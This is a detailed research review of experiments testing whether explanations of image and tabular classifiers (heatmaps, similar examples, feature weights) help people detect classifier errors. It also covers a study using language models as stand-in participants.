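| Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 40.6% | 1.47 | 77.9% | 60.5% | 0.50 |
| Extremal perturbation | 86.7% | 39.7% | 1.37 | 79.0% | 67.5% | 0.35 |
| Conspicuous object | 83.8% | 39.6% | 1.25 | 71.2% | 53.8% | 0.46 |
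| Three neighbours | 89.3% | 36.7% | 1.58 | 79.6% | 67.0% | 0.39 |

(The acceptance rates come from the paper, and d′ follows from them by the formula given earlier.)

On ImageNet, neighbours were the only display with which people accepted both more right labels and fewer wrong ones. The differences are small. Over all pictures, including some altered ones described below, people were right 76.1% of the time with neighbours, 72.4% with the score alone and 72.6% with Grad-CAM. Nguyen and colleagues report that neighbours were significantly better than Grad-CAM and the conspicuous-object heatmap, but not significantly better than the score alone.

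On dog breeds, people were poor at spotting errors with any display, and most displays lowered their accuracy. Over all the dog pictures, accuracy was 61.7% with the score alone, 60.6% with Grad-CAM, 57.2% with neighbours and 56.7% with extremal perturbation. The last two were significantly worse than the score alone, while the one-point drop with Grad-CAM could easily be due to chance. People shown the conspicuous-object heatmap rejected the most wrong labels, apparently because its crude highlighting put them off, but they also rejected the most correct labels.

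Nguyen and colleagues also break the results down by confidence score, which bears on the question of confident mistakes that the text experiments left open. Among ImageNet labels with low scores, people shown neighbours accepted 84% of the right ones and 11% of the wrong ones, compared with 76% and 21% for people shown the score alone. Among labels with high scores, people accepted 55% of the wrong ones with neighbours and 57% with the score alone. So neighbours seem to have helped mainly when the score was low. On dog breeds, people accepted 74% of the high-scoring wrong labels with the score alone, 80% with Grad-CAM and 81% with neighbours. Each of these percentages is based on only about 100 judgements, so a difference of a few points means little.

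### Comparison with a cut-off on the score

A program can also accept or reject labels without human help, by accepting every label whose confidence score reaches some cut-off. Nguyen and colleagues tried cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.95. The best was 0.55 for ImageNet, which gave the right decision on 80.8% of pictures, and 0.50 for dogs, which gave the right decision on 81.1%. To compare people with this method, the researchers reweighted the participants' results to match how often each kind of picture occurs in the full collections, where pictures with correct, high-scoring labels are by far the most common.

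On ImageNet, people with the score alone reached 84.8% on this measure, and people with heatmaps reached up to 88.8%. On dogs, the groups with the score alone or with heatmaps all fell below the cut-off (the paper cites 76.5%). Only the group with neighbours beat it, with 82.9%.

Neighbours gave the best result on dogs here, although they significantly lowered accuracy earlier, because the mix of pictures is different. About 71% of ordinary dog photographs have a right label and a high score, and people accepted 97% of those when shown neighbours, compared with 87% when shown only the score. That outweighs the extra wrong labels they accepted. Most of the gain from Grad-CAM on ImageNet also comes from people accepting more high-scoring right labels, 98% with the heatmap and 92% without it. The conspicuous-object heatmap raised this figure to 96%, although it contains no information about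 the classifier. Similarly, Lai and Tan found that randomly chosen highlights in hotel reviews made people follow the label more.

For each version of the experiment, Nguyen and colleagues also took 150 photographs and changed their pixels very slightly, in a way that is hard for a person to see but calculated to make the classifier fail. Every label on these altered pictures was wrong, so people could not improve their results by agreeing with the classifier more often. On ImageNet, people rejected about 71% of these labels with the score alone and 75% with neighbours. On dogs, they did best with the score alone. The published averages imply that they rejected about 68% of the labels with the score alone, 65% with Grad-CAM and 58% with neighbours.

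The heatmaps were no more useful to people who knew how they worked. In an additional study on ImageNet, 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning did the same task. The six who saw neighbours were right on 76.7% of pictures and the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps on 68.0%, much like the lay participants.

### Why heatmaps for right and wrong breeds look alike

In one of the dog photographs, the classifier labelled an Eskimo dog a malamute. The way Grad-CAM processes such a picture helps explain why a heatmap was of little use.

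The last convolutional layer of the network divides the photograph into a coarse grid. At each position in the grid it records the responses of several hundred detectors, each of which has come to react to some visual pattern during training. One might react to pricked ears and another to dark fur around the eyes. Let $A_k$ be the map of responses of detector $k$ and $s$ the score of the predicted class, here "malamute". Grad-CAM first calculates how much $s$ would rise if detector $k$ responded slightly more strongly, and averages this over all the positions to get a weight $w_k$. It then adds up the maps and sets negative values to zero:

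$$\text{heat} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A_k\Big)$$

Finally it stretches the result over the photograph and colours it.

Malamutes and Eskimo dogs are both sled dogs with pricked ears and a pale muzzle. The detectors for those patterns respond at the head and raise the scores of both breeds, so the heatmap for "malamute" highlights the head, and a heatmap for "Eskimo dog" would probably do the same. Some detectors may count for one breed and against the other, but if the breeds differ in the face, these detectors also respond at the head. Because the heatmap sums over the detectors, it shows where the evidence was but not which patterns provided it.

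A person who sees the red patch over the dog's face will find it sensible, because she would look there herself. To notice the mistake, she would have to know how a malamute's face differs from an Eskimo dog's, which the heatmap doesn't show. Nguyen and colleagues found that both Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation often highlighted the whole face in misclassified dog pictures, and they think this made the wrong labels persuasive. A heatmap could expose an error if it highlighted the snow behind the dog, but a network can confuse two breeds even when it relies on the right part of the picture.

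Neighbours show participants examples of the predicted class, which a heatmap does not. One of the altered ImageNet pictures shows a bee eater (a slender, colourful bird), which the classifier labelled a lorikeet (a small parrot). The neighbours are lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the picture lacks, so a participant can reject the label without having heard of either bird. A heatmap over the bird's body would have looked reasonable for both labels.

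But the comparison exposes an error only if the participant can see the difference. The Eskimo dog's three neighbours are malamutes that the system picked because they resemble this particular dog, so they are the strongest evidence for the wrong label that the training images can offer. This would explain why neighbours helped participants with ImageNet's varied classes and hurt them with dog breeds.

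*Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) also found that the effects of explanations varied from case to case. The study asked 501 people to make decisions about wild mushrooms with the help of a classifier, and compared Grad-CAM, nearest neighbours and named concepts linked to parts of the network. Nearest neighbours improved decisions the most overall. When the classifier was wrong, explanations seemed to help most if they revealed a reason to doubt that particular classification. This is almost true by definition, but it does suggest that the type of display matters less than what it shows in a given case.

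More precise heatmaps may not solve the problem. Researchers often score heatmaps automatically by how well they cover the object that a person has outlined. Nguyen and colleagues compared three such scores with how often participants judged the same pictures correctly, and the correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.22. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) drew artificial heatmaps designed to give away the answer. They asked people with machine-learning experience which of two models was more likely to classify a picture correctly. Accuracy was 75.6% with these heatmaps and 67.8% without any, but the sample was small and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.249).

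### Explanations without class names

Participants in these experiments could use what they already knew about lorikeets or dogs. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) hid the class names to test whether the explanations themselves look different for right and wrong predictions. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each, using ImageNet and a collection of photographs of 200 bird species.

They tested Grad-CAM and three classifiers designed to be easier to understand. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of the picture, and its heatmap shows that evidence directly. ProtoPNet compares regions of the picture with patches of training images that it has learnt to treat as typical of a species. ProtoTree makes the same kind of comparison, but in a series of yes-or-no steps.

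In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that it was right.

| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |
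| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 points |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 points |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to see evidence as support for what one has been led to expect. But the experiment had no group without explanations, because with the class names hidden such a group would have had nothing to judge. People may tend to answer "correct" when they have little information, so we can't tell from these figures whether the explanations caused the overreliance. The small differences between how people judged right and wrong predictions are more informative, although with 50 people per study the smallest could be due to chance.

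In the second task, participants saw four candidate classes for the same picture, each with its own explanation, and tried to pick the correct one. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM on birds, participants were right 71.2% of the time when the classifier's own first choice was correct, and 26.4% when it wasn't. When Kim and colleagues instead asked which class the classifier had chosen, participants answered correctly in 53.6% of the cases where the classifier was wrong. Participants could often tell which species the classifier favoured, but not whether it was mistaken.

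The BagNet results support the account of why heatmaps fail. BagNet always predicts the class with the strongest heatmap, so participants only had to find the reddest of the four heatmaps to identify the predicted class. They identified it in 50.4% of cases when the prediction was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps for the most likely classes look much the same to people.

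*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that participants in *HIVE*'s test of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree did not see how strongly each patch matched, and that the test did not follow the steps by which such classifiers reach a decision. Kim and colleagues had simplified the displays because pilot participants found the full versions overwhelming. They also found that people's ratings of how similar two patches were had almost no relation to ProtoTree's own scores (a correlation of 0.06), so patches that the classifier treated as a strong match could look dissimilar to people.

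### Choosing which images to show

If neighbours fail because they are the examples that make the wrong class look most plausible, different examples might work better. Several later experiments have tried this.

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built classifiers that compare a picture with training images part by part. Some participants saw up to five training images of the predicted class, with boxes marking the five pairs of patches that counted most in the match, such as two birds' beaks. Others saw similar training images without boxes, chosen by a classifier that compares whole images, or only a label and a confidence score from an ordinary network. About 60 people tested each version on each of two collections, ImageNet and the 200 bird species, and half the labels shown were wrong.

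| Birds | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and score only | 89.9% | 58.8% | 31.1 points |
| Plain neighbours | 96.3% | 66.8% | 29.5 points |
| Neighbours with marked patches (best version) | 86.0% | 46.6% | 39.4 points |

(The 96.3% follows from the published rejection rates.)

Plain neighbours made people accept more right and wrong labels, while marked patches made them accept fewer of both, with a much larger drop for the wrong ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates was therefore wider with marked patches. But d′ is highest for plain neighbours, at 1.35, compared with 1.17 for marked patches and 1.05 for the score alone, because d′ gives a lot of weight to a rate as close to 100% as 96.3%. These numbers alone are not a sound basis for ranking the displays, especially as each group judged a different classifier's labels on different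 pictures.

One comparison avoids this problem, because some participants saw the same pictures and training images as the marked-patch group, but without the boxes. They were right 65.7% of the time on birds, compared with 69.7% with boxes, a statistically significant difference. On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference, and people with no explanation did best, with 81.6% compared with 75.8% for plain neighbours. This reverses the earlier ImageNet result. The researchers say this may be because the pictures and classifiers differed between groups. The advantage of neighbours on everyday objects is therefore less certain than the 2021 experiment alone suggests.

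Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, added the rival classes. Instead of five images from the predicted species, participants saw one image from each of the five species that the classifier considered most likely. For one bird in the paper, the classifier's label is "Caspian tern" and the correct one is "elegant tern". Five Caspian terns look like a good match for this bird until an elegant tern appears next to them. In a study with 60 people, accuracy at accepting or rejecting labels rose from 54.6% with images of one species to 64.6% with images of five. The researchers attribute the gain to less overreliance. (They also state that people had accepted 81.5% of wrong labels with plain neighbours in the 2022 experiment, but that was the acceptance rate for all labels. For wrong ones it was 66.8%.)

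This display works only if the correct class is among those shown. One of the bird classifiers ranked the correct class among its ten likeliest for nearly 99% of test pictures, so this is usually a safe assumption for birds. The assumption fails for an animal that the classifier has no class for.

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, showed people typical examples of the predicted class instead of close matches to the input. Their task used handwritten digits in Kannada, a script from southern India that their participants, native English speakers recruited online, were unlikely to know. To illustrate with familiar digits, suppose someone writes a 1 with a long stroke at the top and the classifier labels it a 7. The nearest 7s in the training data will be careless ones that look rather like a 1, so they make the label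 seem right, whereas three ordinary 7s would make it look doubtful.

The method first uses LIME on 1,000 training images of each digit to find the regions that matter most to the classifier. It keeps regions that recur across images, then checks that the classifier's confidence really depends on them and removes near-duplicates, which leaves up to seven regions per digit. Next it builds a prototype $P$ of the digit by taking, for every pixel, the median value over all training images of that digit. Finally it gives each training image $N$ of the predicted digit a score for how far it departs from the prototype in the important regions:

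$$L(N) = \sum_{i=1}^{7} \lVert M_i \odot (N - P) \rVert^2$$

Here $M_i$ is a mask that keeps region $i$ and blanks out the rest of the image. The three images with the lowest scores become the explanation.

Ford and Keane showed 98 people 36 digits, half of them with wrong labels. One group saw three ordinary nearest neighbours, and the other saw three typical examples chosen by the new method. On a scale from 1 to 5, people with typical examples rated wrong labels as less correct (2.49, compared with 2.83) and right labels about the same (4.33 and 4.35). They judged 70% of labels correctly and 17% incorrectly, compared with 65% and 21% in the other group. The remaining answers presumably fell in the middle of the scale. People with typical examples also took less time, 12.9 seconds per digit compared with 15.7.

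People became more doubtful of wrong labels without becoming more doubtful of right ones, as one would want from better error detection. But they did not find the typical examples more helpful or trust the system more. The experiment had no condition that showed only the prediction, so it can't show that typical examples are better than none, and ordinary neighbours may have misled people on this task. Kannada digits are also clean, centred shapes with an obvious average form, whereas the pixel-by-pixel median of a thousand photographs of malamutes, taken from every angle, would be a blur.

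### Knowledge of the classes or of the classifier

A sceptic might say that similar images help because they show people what a lorikeet looks like, as a field guide would, and not because of what they reveal about the classifier's reasoning. On this view, they are not really explanations.

The 2021 experiment partly tests this, because all the groups saw three sample photographs of the predicted class before each question. On ImageNet, people with neighbours still did better than people with the score alone. But the group with neighbours saw six photographs of the class while the others saw three, and no group saw six random ones. The advantage may have come from the extra pictures rather than their similarity to the new one.

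Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen also asked participants whether they already knew each class. If people only learned about unfamiliar classes from neighbours, neighbours should make little difference on familiar ones. But people shown neighbours were more accurate than people shown only the score, by 3.4 points on ImageNet classes they knew and 4.4 points on classes they didn't. This counts against the simplest version of the objection but doesn't settle the matter, because someone who knows what a gown is may not know how ImageNet distinguishes "gown", "hoopskirt" and "overskirt", and could learn this from the neighbours.

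The later experiments mostly support the sceptic's view. Ford and Keane's formula for choosing examples does not include the new image, which can influence the choice only through the label the classifier gave it and any earlier narrowing of the candidates. Their examples were further from the new image in pixel terms than ordinary neighbours, and people spotted more errors with them. In *PCNN*, the improvement came from pictures of other species, like those a field guide shows on its page of similar birds.

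The best evidence that such images help people comes from marked patches, which are boxes showing which parts of two images the classifier matched. They improved people's accuracy on birds when everything else on the screen stayed the same. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen suggest that people grew suspicious when a box fell on the background. If so, they were checking the classifier's reasoning and finding it poor. The boxes may also have helped by showing people where to compare two birds, such as at the beak or the wing.

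The reason the pictures help matters to whoever designs the display, though not to someone who only has to accept or reject a label. If the pictures help by teaching people about the classes, a few well-chosen reference photographs of the most likely species might work as well as any explanation method, and an ornithologist would gain little from either. The 2021 experiment included 11 specialists, but their results can't settle this because they were experts in machine learning, not in the things they were looking at.

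## Similar cases with their true labels: income and occupation

In most of the picture experiments, the similar images all came from the class the classifier had predicted, so participants could see what a malamute looks like but not how often the classifier had mistaken other dogs for malamutes. A fuller display shows both the true label of each similar case and the label the classifier gave it. If the classifier had also called the moderator's three harmless "I would kill to" comments toxic, this display would give her a direct reason to doubt the same label on the fourth.

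*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compared a display of similar cases and their true labels with a feature-based display. Participants also thought aloud, which gives some evidence of why they accepted or rejected the classifier's label.

### Two tasks and two displays

In one task, participants read nine facts about a person from 2018 US census data, such as age, education, occupation and weekly working hours, and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the other, they read an online biography and decided whether its subject was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. The classifier for each task was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The income classifier was right on 80.8% of ordinary cases, and the occupation classifier was right on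 75.4% of ordinary biographies.

The feature-based display used LIME. For incomes, it was a bar chart, with bars to the right for facts that suggested a high income and to the left for facts that suggested a low one. For biographies, it coloured the words with the largest weights red if they supported the predicted profession and blue if they supported another. The example-based display showed the two training cases most similar to the new one, each with the classifier's prediction and the true label. Copying the true label of the most similar case would have been right for 63% of the incomes and 60% of the biographies, so the examples did not reliably reveal the correct answer.

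Each of the 26 participants did one of the two tasks. They practised on five cases and learnt the correct answers, then judged 16 new cases alone and without feedback. Afterwards they judged the same 16 cases in a different order with the classifier's prediction. They also saw features for eight of the cases and examples for the other eight, and about half the participants started with each display. Chen and colleagues chose the cases so that the classifier was right on five of the eight in each set (62.5%).

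The study had no prediction-only condition, so its comparisons with unaided work include the effect of the label itself.

### Accuracy on right and wrong predictions

| Correct answers | Alone | With features | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, all cases | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Income, classifier right | 73.1% | 86.2% | 90.8% |
| Income, classifier wrong | 41.0% | 17.9% | 38.5% |
| Biographies, all cases | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |
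| Biographies, classifier right | 67.7% | 89.2% | 84.6% |
| Biographies, classifier wrong | 47.4% | 23.1% | 48.7% |

(The figures for all cases come from the paper. The others are not printed there as numbers, but follow from its published counts.)

Participants were more accurate with examples than when they worked alone, clearly on biographies (p = 0.04) and less certainly on incomes (p = 0.07). Features did not significantly change their overall accuracy on either task. They made participants more accurate when the classifier was right and less accurate when it was wrong, though the drop on incomes could be chance (p = 0.09). When the classifier was wrong, participants did about as well with examples as they did alone.

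In the two tasks combined, participants gave 114 correct answers out of 130 with either display when the classifier was right. When it was wrong, they gave 16 correct answers out of 78 with features and 34 out of 78 with examples. Participants did better with examples only because they rejected more wrong labels, as we would expect if examples improved error detection.

The income task has two possible answers, so its figures also convert into acceptance rates. With features, people accepted 86% of right labels and 82% of wrong ones, a d′ of 0.17. With examples, they accepted 91% and 62%, a d′ of 1.03. Before they saw any labels, their own answers matched 73% of the right ones and 59% of the wrong ones, a d′ of 0.39. People with features therefore separated right labels from wrong ones less well than they would have by keeping their own answers.

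On both tasks, people with examples were more accurate than people alone (about 60%) and than the classifier (62.5%). Chen and colleagues describe this as complementary performance, but it depends on the unusually high share of wrong predictions. If people accepted and rejected labels at the same rates while the income classifier had its ordinary accuracy of 80.8%, they would be right in

$$0.808 \times 0.908 + 0.192 \times 0.385 \approx 0.81$$

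of cases, almost exactly as often as the classifier alone. The same calculation for biographies gives 76%, against 75.4% for the classifier. With features, it gives about 73% on each task, so there people would do better to accept every label. The advantage of examples over features survives the change, but the advantage over the classifier all but disappears.

### Three routes to rejecting a label

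Chen and colleagues identified three ways participants came to override the classifier, based on the recordings. One was their own strong opinion about the answer. A participant who read about a truck driver knew that drivers who haul private goods can earn quite a lot, and decided to ignore the prediction.

Participants also used what they knew about the features to find fault with the explanation. One participant, reading the biography of an adjunct clinical lecturer, noticed that the classifier had picked up the word "university" but not "adjunct", and took this as a sign that the person was not a professor. With examples, participants used the same kind of knowledge to decide whether two people were really alike. One rejected a comparison because the difference between an associate's and a bachelor's degree can matter at the age in question.

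The remaining way to detect a wrong prediction was to notice a sign that the classifier was unreliable on this kind of case. One participant saw that its predictions for the two similar people were "completely off from the actual income".

Following one of these routes can also lead a person to reject a correct label. With feature-based explanations, participants gave a wrong answer in 6 of the 95 cases where they had been right on their own and the classifier was also right. Most of these reversals happened because participants disagreed with a detail of the explanation, such as the exact weight of a feature. With example-based explanations, there were no such reversals in 88 cases.

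Feature explanations also seem to have weakened people's own opinions. In the biography task, the highlights were in the text itself, and one participant described scanning the pink and blue words instead of reading more. Another complained that the highlights made them think less, even when the highlighted words were uninformative. This fits the toxic-comment experiment by Carton and colleagues, in which people with highlights decided faster. With examples, participants could read the new case before looking at the similar ones, or skip the similar ones entirely.

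This did harm when participants had been right on their own and the classifier was wrong. With features, they gave up their right answer in 18 of 31 such cases. In eight of the 18, they said they had no strong opinion and deferred to the classifier, and in six they found the explanation convincing. In the other four, they disagreed with the explanation, for instance because the highlighted words seemed meaningless, but accepted the label anyway. These four cases count against the hope that people will reject a label once they see a bad reason for it.

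### Visible errors on similar cases

Chen and colleagues also recorded whether the classifier had misclassified both, one or neither of the two examples on the screen. They report the counts separately for each task and each combination of right and wrong first answers. The totals below are sums of those counts and do not appear in the paper.

| Displays with a wrong prediction | Number | Participant right alone | Participant right with display |
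|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 78 | 31 (40%) | 16 (21%) |
| Examples, classifier wrong on both | 23 | 15 (65%) | 20 (87%) |
| Examples, classifier wrong on one | 22 | 10 (45%) | 5 (23%) |
| Examples, classifier right on both | 33 | 13 (39%) | 9 (27%) |

Both examples showed the classifier failing in 23 of the 78 displays with a wrong prediction, and in none of the 130 displays with a right one. Seeing two failures was therefore a reliable warning, and participants acted on it, answering correctly in 20 of the 23 cases. In the other 55 displays with a wrong prediction, they answered correctly only 14 times (25%), little better than the 21% they achieved with features.

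When the classifier was wrong, most of the advantage of examples over features came in cases where participants could see that it had also erred on similar cases. Participants gave 34 correct answers with examples and 16 with features, a difference of 18. If they had answered only 25% of the 23 cases with two visible errors correctly, the same rate as in the rest, they would have lost about 14 of those 18 extra correct answers.

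This does not prove that the visible errors caused the improvement, because they were not assigned to cases at random. Working alone, participants had been right in 15 of these 23 cases but in only 23 of the other 55, so the cases with a warning were also easier for them. Separating the cases by the participants' first answers can roughly account for this difference.

| Classifier wrong | Right alone and right at the end | Wrong alone but right at the end |
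|---|---|---|
| Features | 13 of 31 | 3 of 47 |
| Examples, two visible errors | 13 of 15 | 7 of 8 |
| Examples, one visible error or none | 11 of 23 | 3 of 32 |

Unless the classifier had visibly failed on both examples, the results for examples still look much like those for features, whether or not participants had started with the right answer. There were only seven corrections, but they are especially informative. The participant and the classifier had both been wrong, so the participant had no correct answer to return to, and the display must have supplied something new. The recordings also support this. Most participants who had been right alone were keen to discredit the prediction once they noticed that the classifier had failed on both examples, and they became more confident in their own answer.

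In 59 displays, the classifier had misclassified exactly one of the two examples, and its prediction was wrong in 22 of them (37%). The share of wrong predictions in the whole study was the same, so the prediction was no more likely to be wrong when one example was misclassified. Yet seeing one error made participants less likely to accept a correct prediction. When they had been wrong alone and the classifier was right, they corrected themselves in 21 of 27 cases if it had classified both examples correctly, but in only 5 of 15 if it had misclassified one.

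The warning was also absent for about 70% of the wrong predictions, because the classifier had been right on at least one of the two examples. In ordinary use, where errors are rarer, both examples would show errors on only about 6% of screens. The warning can reveal an error only if the classifier also fails on similar cases, which Schemmer and colleagues call a systematic error. When the classifier makes an isolated mistake among cases it usually gets right, the user sees two reassuring examples.

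### Warning signs in the feature-based display

The published counts suggest that the lack of such a warning is not why features did badly. Some participants took nearly balanced weights for and against a prediction as a bad sign, and Zhang and colleagues had hoped people would notice the same thing in their coloured bars. Chen and colleagues therefore marked the explanations in which the difference between the total weight for and the total weight against was in the lowest quarter of the cases they used.

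Balanced weights of this kind appeared in 41 of the 78 displays with a wrong prediction and in 23 of the 130 with a right one. They gave more false alarms than two misclassified examples did, but they also appeared with more of the errors. Participants made almost no use of them. When the prediction was wrong, participants answered correctly in 9 of the 41 cases with balanced weights (22%) and in 7 of the other 37 (19%). Among the cases where participants had been right on their own and the classifier was wrong, Chen and colleagues found only two in which someone noticed the balance.

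On the income task, a simple program that reversed the label only when the weights were balanced would have been right in 72 of 104 cases (69%), compared with 61% for people shown features. A program that reversed the label only when both examples were misclassified would have been right in 78 of 104 cases (75%), compared with 71% for people shown examples. These rules come from the same data they are tested on, so they would probably do somewhat worse on new cases. Still, they show that people acted on most of the warning signs in the examples but missed almost all of those in the features.

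Misclassified examples are easier to notice than balanced weights because the screen shows both the predicted label and the true one. To see that the weights balance, a participant has to add up bars or shades of colour and know that a balance matters.

### What the true labels add

Participants who saw two errors among the similar cases may have used the true labels to guess the answer directly, rather than as a warning about the classifier. Suppose the classifier predicts that a person earns less than $50,000, and it predicted the same for two similar people who in fact earned more. A participant could conclude that the classifier fails on people like this, or she could ignore the classifier and conclude that people like this earn more than $50,000. Because there are only two possible answers, both lines of reasoning lead her to the same one, and the counts don't show which one she used.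 One participant said that they trusted the true labels of the similar cases more than the classifier's prediction.

On the simpler account, the display gave participants a second opinion based on the true labels of similar people, and participants may not have needed the classifier's predictions for those people. A direct test would show everyone the same examples with their true labels, but show the classifier's predictions for those examples to only half the participants.

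True labels can also teach people about the task, as reference photographs do for birds. In the biography task, one participant noticed that the new biography and one of the examples mentioned the same organisation, learnt from the example that it had to do with teaching, and changed the answer from psychologist to teacher. Another correctly rejected the label "teacher" because the biography mentioned the same sort of sophisticated art venues as the two examples, which were both about professors. Chen and colleagues saw more of this learning with biographies than with incomes, perhaps because a text contains more details to discover.

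Other experiments are consistent with the idea that seeing the classifier's errors or the true labels matters. Wang and Yin, whose work Chen and colleagues discuss, found no advantage of examples over features, but they chose only examples that the classifier had gotten right, so participants never saw it fail. Casolin and colleagues showed examples without true labels and found no benefit over showing the prediction alone. Both experiments also differed from Chen and colleagues' in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

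However, information about past errors does not always help. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), users who saw the system's past performance still tended to follow its advice when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that such a display adds complexity without explaining the model. People who see a general record must also work out whether the past failures are relevant to the current case, whereas a nearest neighbour is shown because it resembles that case.

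Showing more than two examples might give people a more precise warning. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) presents a tool for heart recordings that shows the class labels of many neighbours at once. Users can see how many neighbours share the predicted class and whether those that don't are among the closest. If the classifier predicts "normal" but the ten most similar recordings all have another label, the prediction looks doubtful even if most of the remaining neighbours are labelled "normal". Showing more neighbours could also reduce the problem of the single misclassified example, which carries much less weight among 50 neighbours than among two, but it gives people more to read.

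### How far the results can be trusted

The counts are small, and the cases are not independent. Each of the 26 participants contributed three wrong predictions with each display, so a few observant people could account for many of the 20 correct answers in the 23 cases with two visible errors. An ordinary significance test comparing 20 out of 23 with 14 out of 55 would treat the 78 cases as 78 separate people and overstate the certainty.

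Chen and colleagues call their statistical tests exploratory and advise readers to look at the trends instead of the p-values. The tests compare each display with unaided work, not the displays with each other. Participants always worked unaided first, so part of any improvement may come from seeing a case for the second time. Seeing a case again can't explain the difference between features and examples, because participants saw both in the second round, in varying order.

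Chen and colleagues advertised on Twitter and on message boards inside a large technology company, and picked 26 of 237 volunteers. Nearly three quarters had a graduate degree, and about as many either used machine learning often or considered themselves experts in it. Such people know that a classifier that is wrong about two similar cases is likely to be wrong about the case at hand, while a census clerk or a recruiter might treat the two errors as bad luck. The researchers found no significant effect of background, but with so few participants they could have detected only a very large one.

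One result hints that people can use examples without knowing much about the subject. The five participants who did worst alone, with 43.8% correct, reached 70.0% with examples and 52.5% with features. People chosen for low scores tend to do better the next time by chance, but that applies equally to both displays. Chen and colleagues argue that people who know little about a task can't rely on their own opinion or judge the features, and that a visible error is the one sign they can still use. The comparison rests on 40 decisions per display.

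Thinking aloud may have helped too. People explaining their reasoning to a researcher on a video call probably study the screen more carefully than people working alone. This could favour examples, which take longer to read and compare. Asked which display they preferred, 11 participants chose features, 10 chose examples and 5 had no preference. Of the 11 who preferred features, 7 had been more accurate with examples. If people could switch explanations on and off at work, some would switch off the display that they use more accurately.

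Finally, participants saw wrong predictions about twice as often as they would with the income classifier in ordinary use. Participants received no feedback during this part of the study, but the misclassified examples on many screens may still have made them suspicious.

### Language models in place of participants

In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) repeated the two tasks, replacing the people with 14 language models that accept both text and images, including GPT-5, Claude 4.8 Opus and Mistral Small 3.2. They wanted to know whether such models could help researchers decide which explanations are worth testing on humans.

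The original cases were not available, so Kenny and colleagues reconstructed them. They trained new random forests on census data and biographies, and selected cases that these classifiers got right about 62.5% of the time. Each language model answered 416 cases per task, under three conditions: without advice, with the classifier's label and LIME weights, and with the label and two similar cases, each shown with its true label and the classifier's prediction. In every prompt, the researchers told the model to pretend to be a study participant with some technical knowledge of machine learning, and gave it five solved cases as practice.

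Kenny and colleagues then ranked the three conditions by overall accuracy and compared the order with the one Chen and colleagues had found. For incomes, people had done best with examples, then alone, then with features. Four of the 14 models produced this order, nine swapped two neighbouring conditions, and one had a tie. The researchers measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. All 14 correlations were 0.5 or higher.

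A correlation of at least 0.5 is weak evidence here, because a model that ranked the three conditions at random would reach it half the time. Three of the six possible orders give a correlation that high. For six of the models, the range of uncertainty around the correlation also included negative values. The more useful finding is that all 14 models were more accurate with examples than with features on the income task. Every order that gives a correlation of 0.5 or more places examples above features, and so does the one with a tie. The models all answered much the same cases, though, so these are not 14 independent tests.

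The biographies were a less informative test because the language models identified professions so accurately without advice that an explanation could help only a little. Kenny and colleagues left this task out of their main analysis.

The results suggest that two similar cases with true labels contain more usable information about incomes than LIME weights do, at least for a reader that goes through everything on the screen. The results do not show that people use this information. People in the original study overlooked balanced weights that would have warned them of many errors, and a language model may overlook different things. A model can also answer better by treating the two similar cases as additions to the five solved examples in its prompt, without judging whether the classifier is reliable.

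For these reasons the work is not a replication of the human experiment, and Kenny and colleagues say they do not expect it to replace user testing. They compare their results with people's only on how the displays rank by overall accuracy, not on the size of the differences or on whether the benefit came from wrong predictions. Like the original experiment, the work has no condition that shows only the classifier's label. A replication would need a group that sees only that label, and enough new participants to compare the displays separately on right and wrong predictions.

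## Similar cases without labels, and misleading explanations

In the income and biography tasks, people rejected wrong labels mostly when they could see that the classifier had also failed on both similar cases. When similar cases are shown without labels, people can't see those failures. Casolin and colleagues tested this kind of display with photographs of birds. Unlike the income and biography study, theirs included a group that saw only the classifier's label.

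### Bird photographs without labels

The 274 participants were 133 psychology students, 95 workers on Mechanical Turk and 46 people recruited in person at a university. Each looked at 12 photographs from the collection of 200 bird species. They named the species using a reference picture for each candidate, saw the classifier's label, and then kept or changed their answer. The classifier was right on seven of the 12 birds, about as often as people in a pilot study. Participants knew only that it was about as accurate as an average person, and they did not learn the correct answers until the end.

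One group saw only the classifier's label. Another also saw SHAP highlights over the parts of the photograph that had contributed to the label. A third saw the two training photographs that the network treated as most similar to the new one, without their species names or the labels the classifier had given them. The fourth saw both the highlights and the similar photographs. Casolin and colleagues left out the names and labels to make the similar photographs comparable to the highlights, which contain no such information.

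| Shown with the label | Right at first | Right at the end | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% | 29.9 points |
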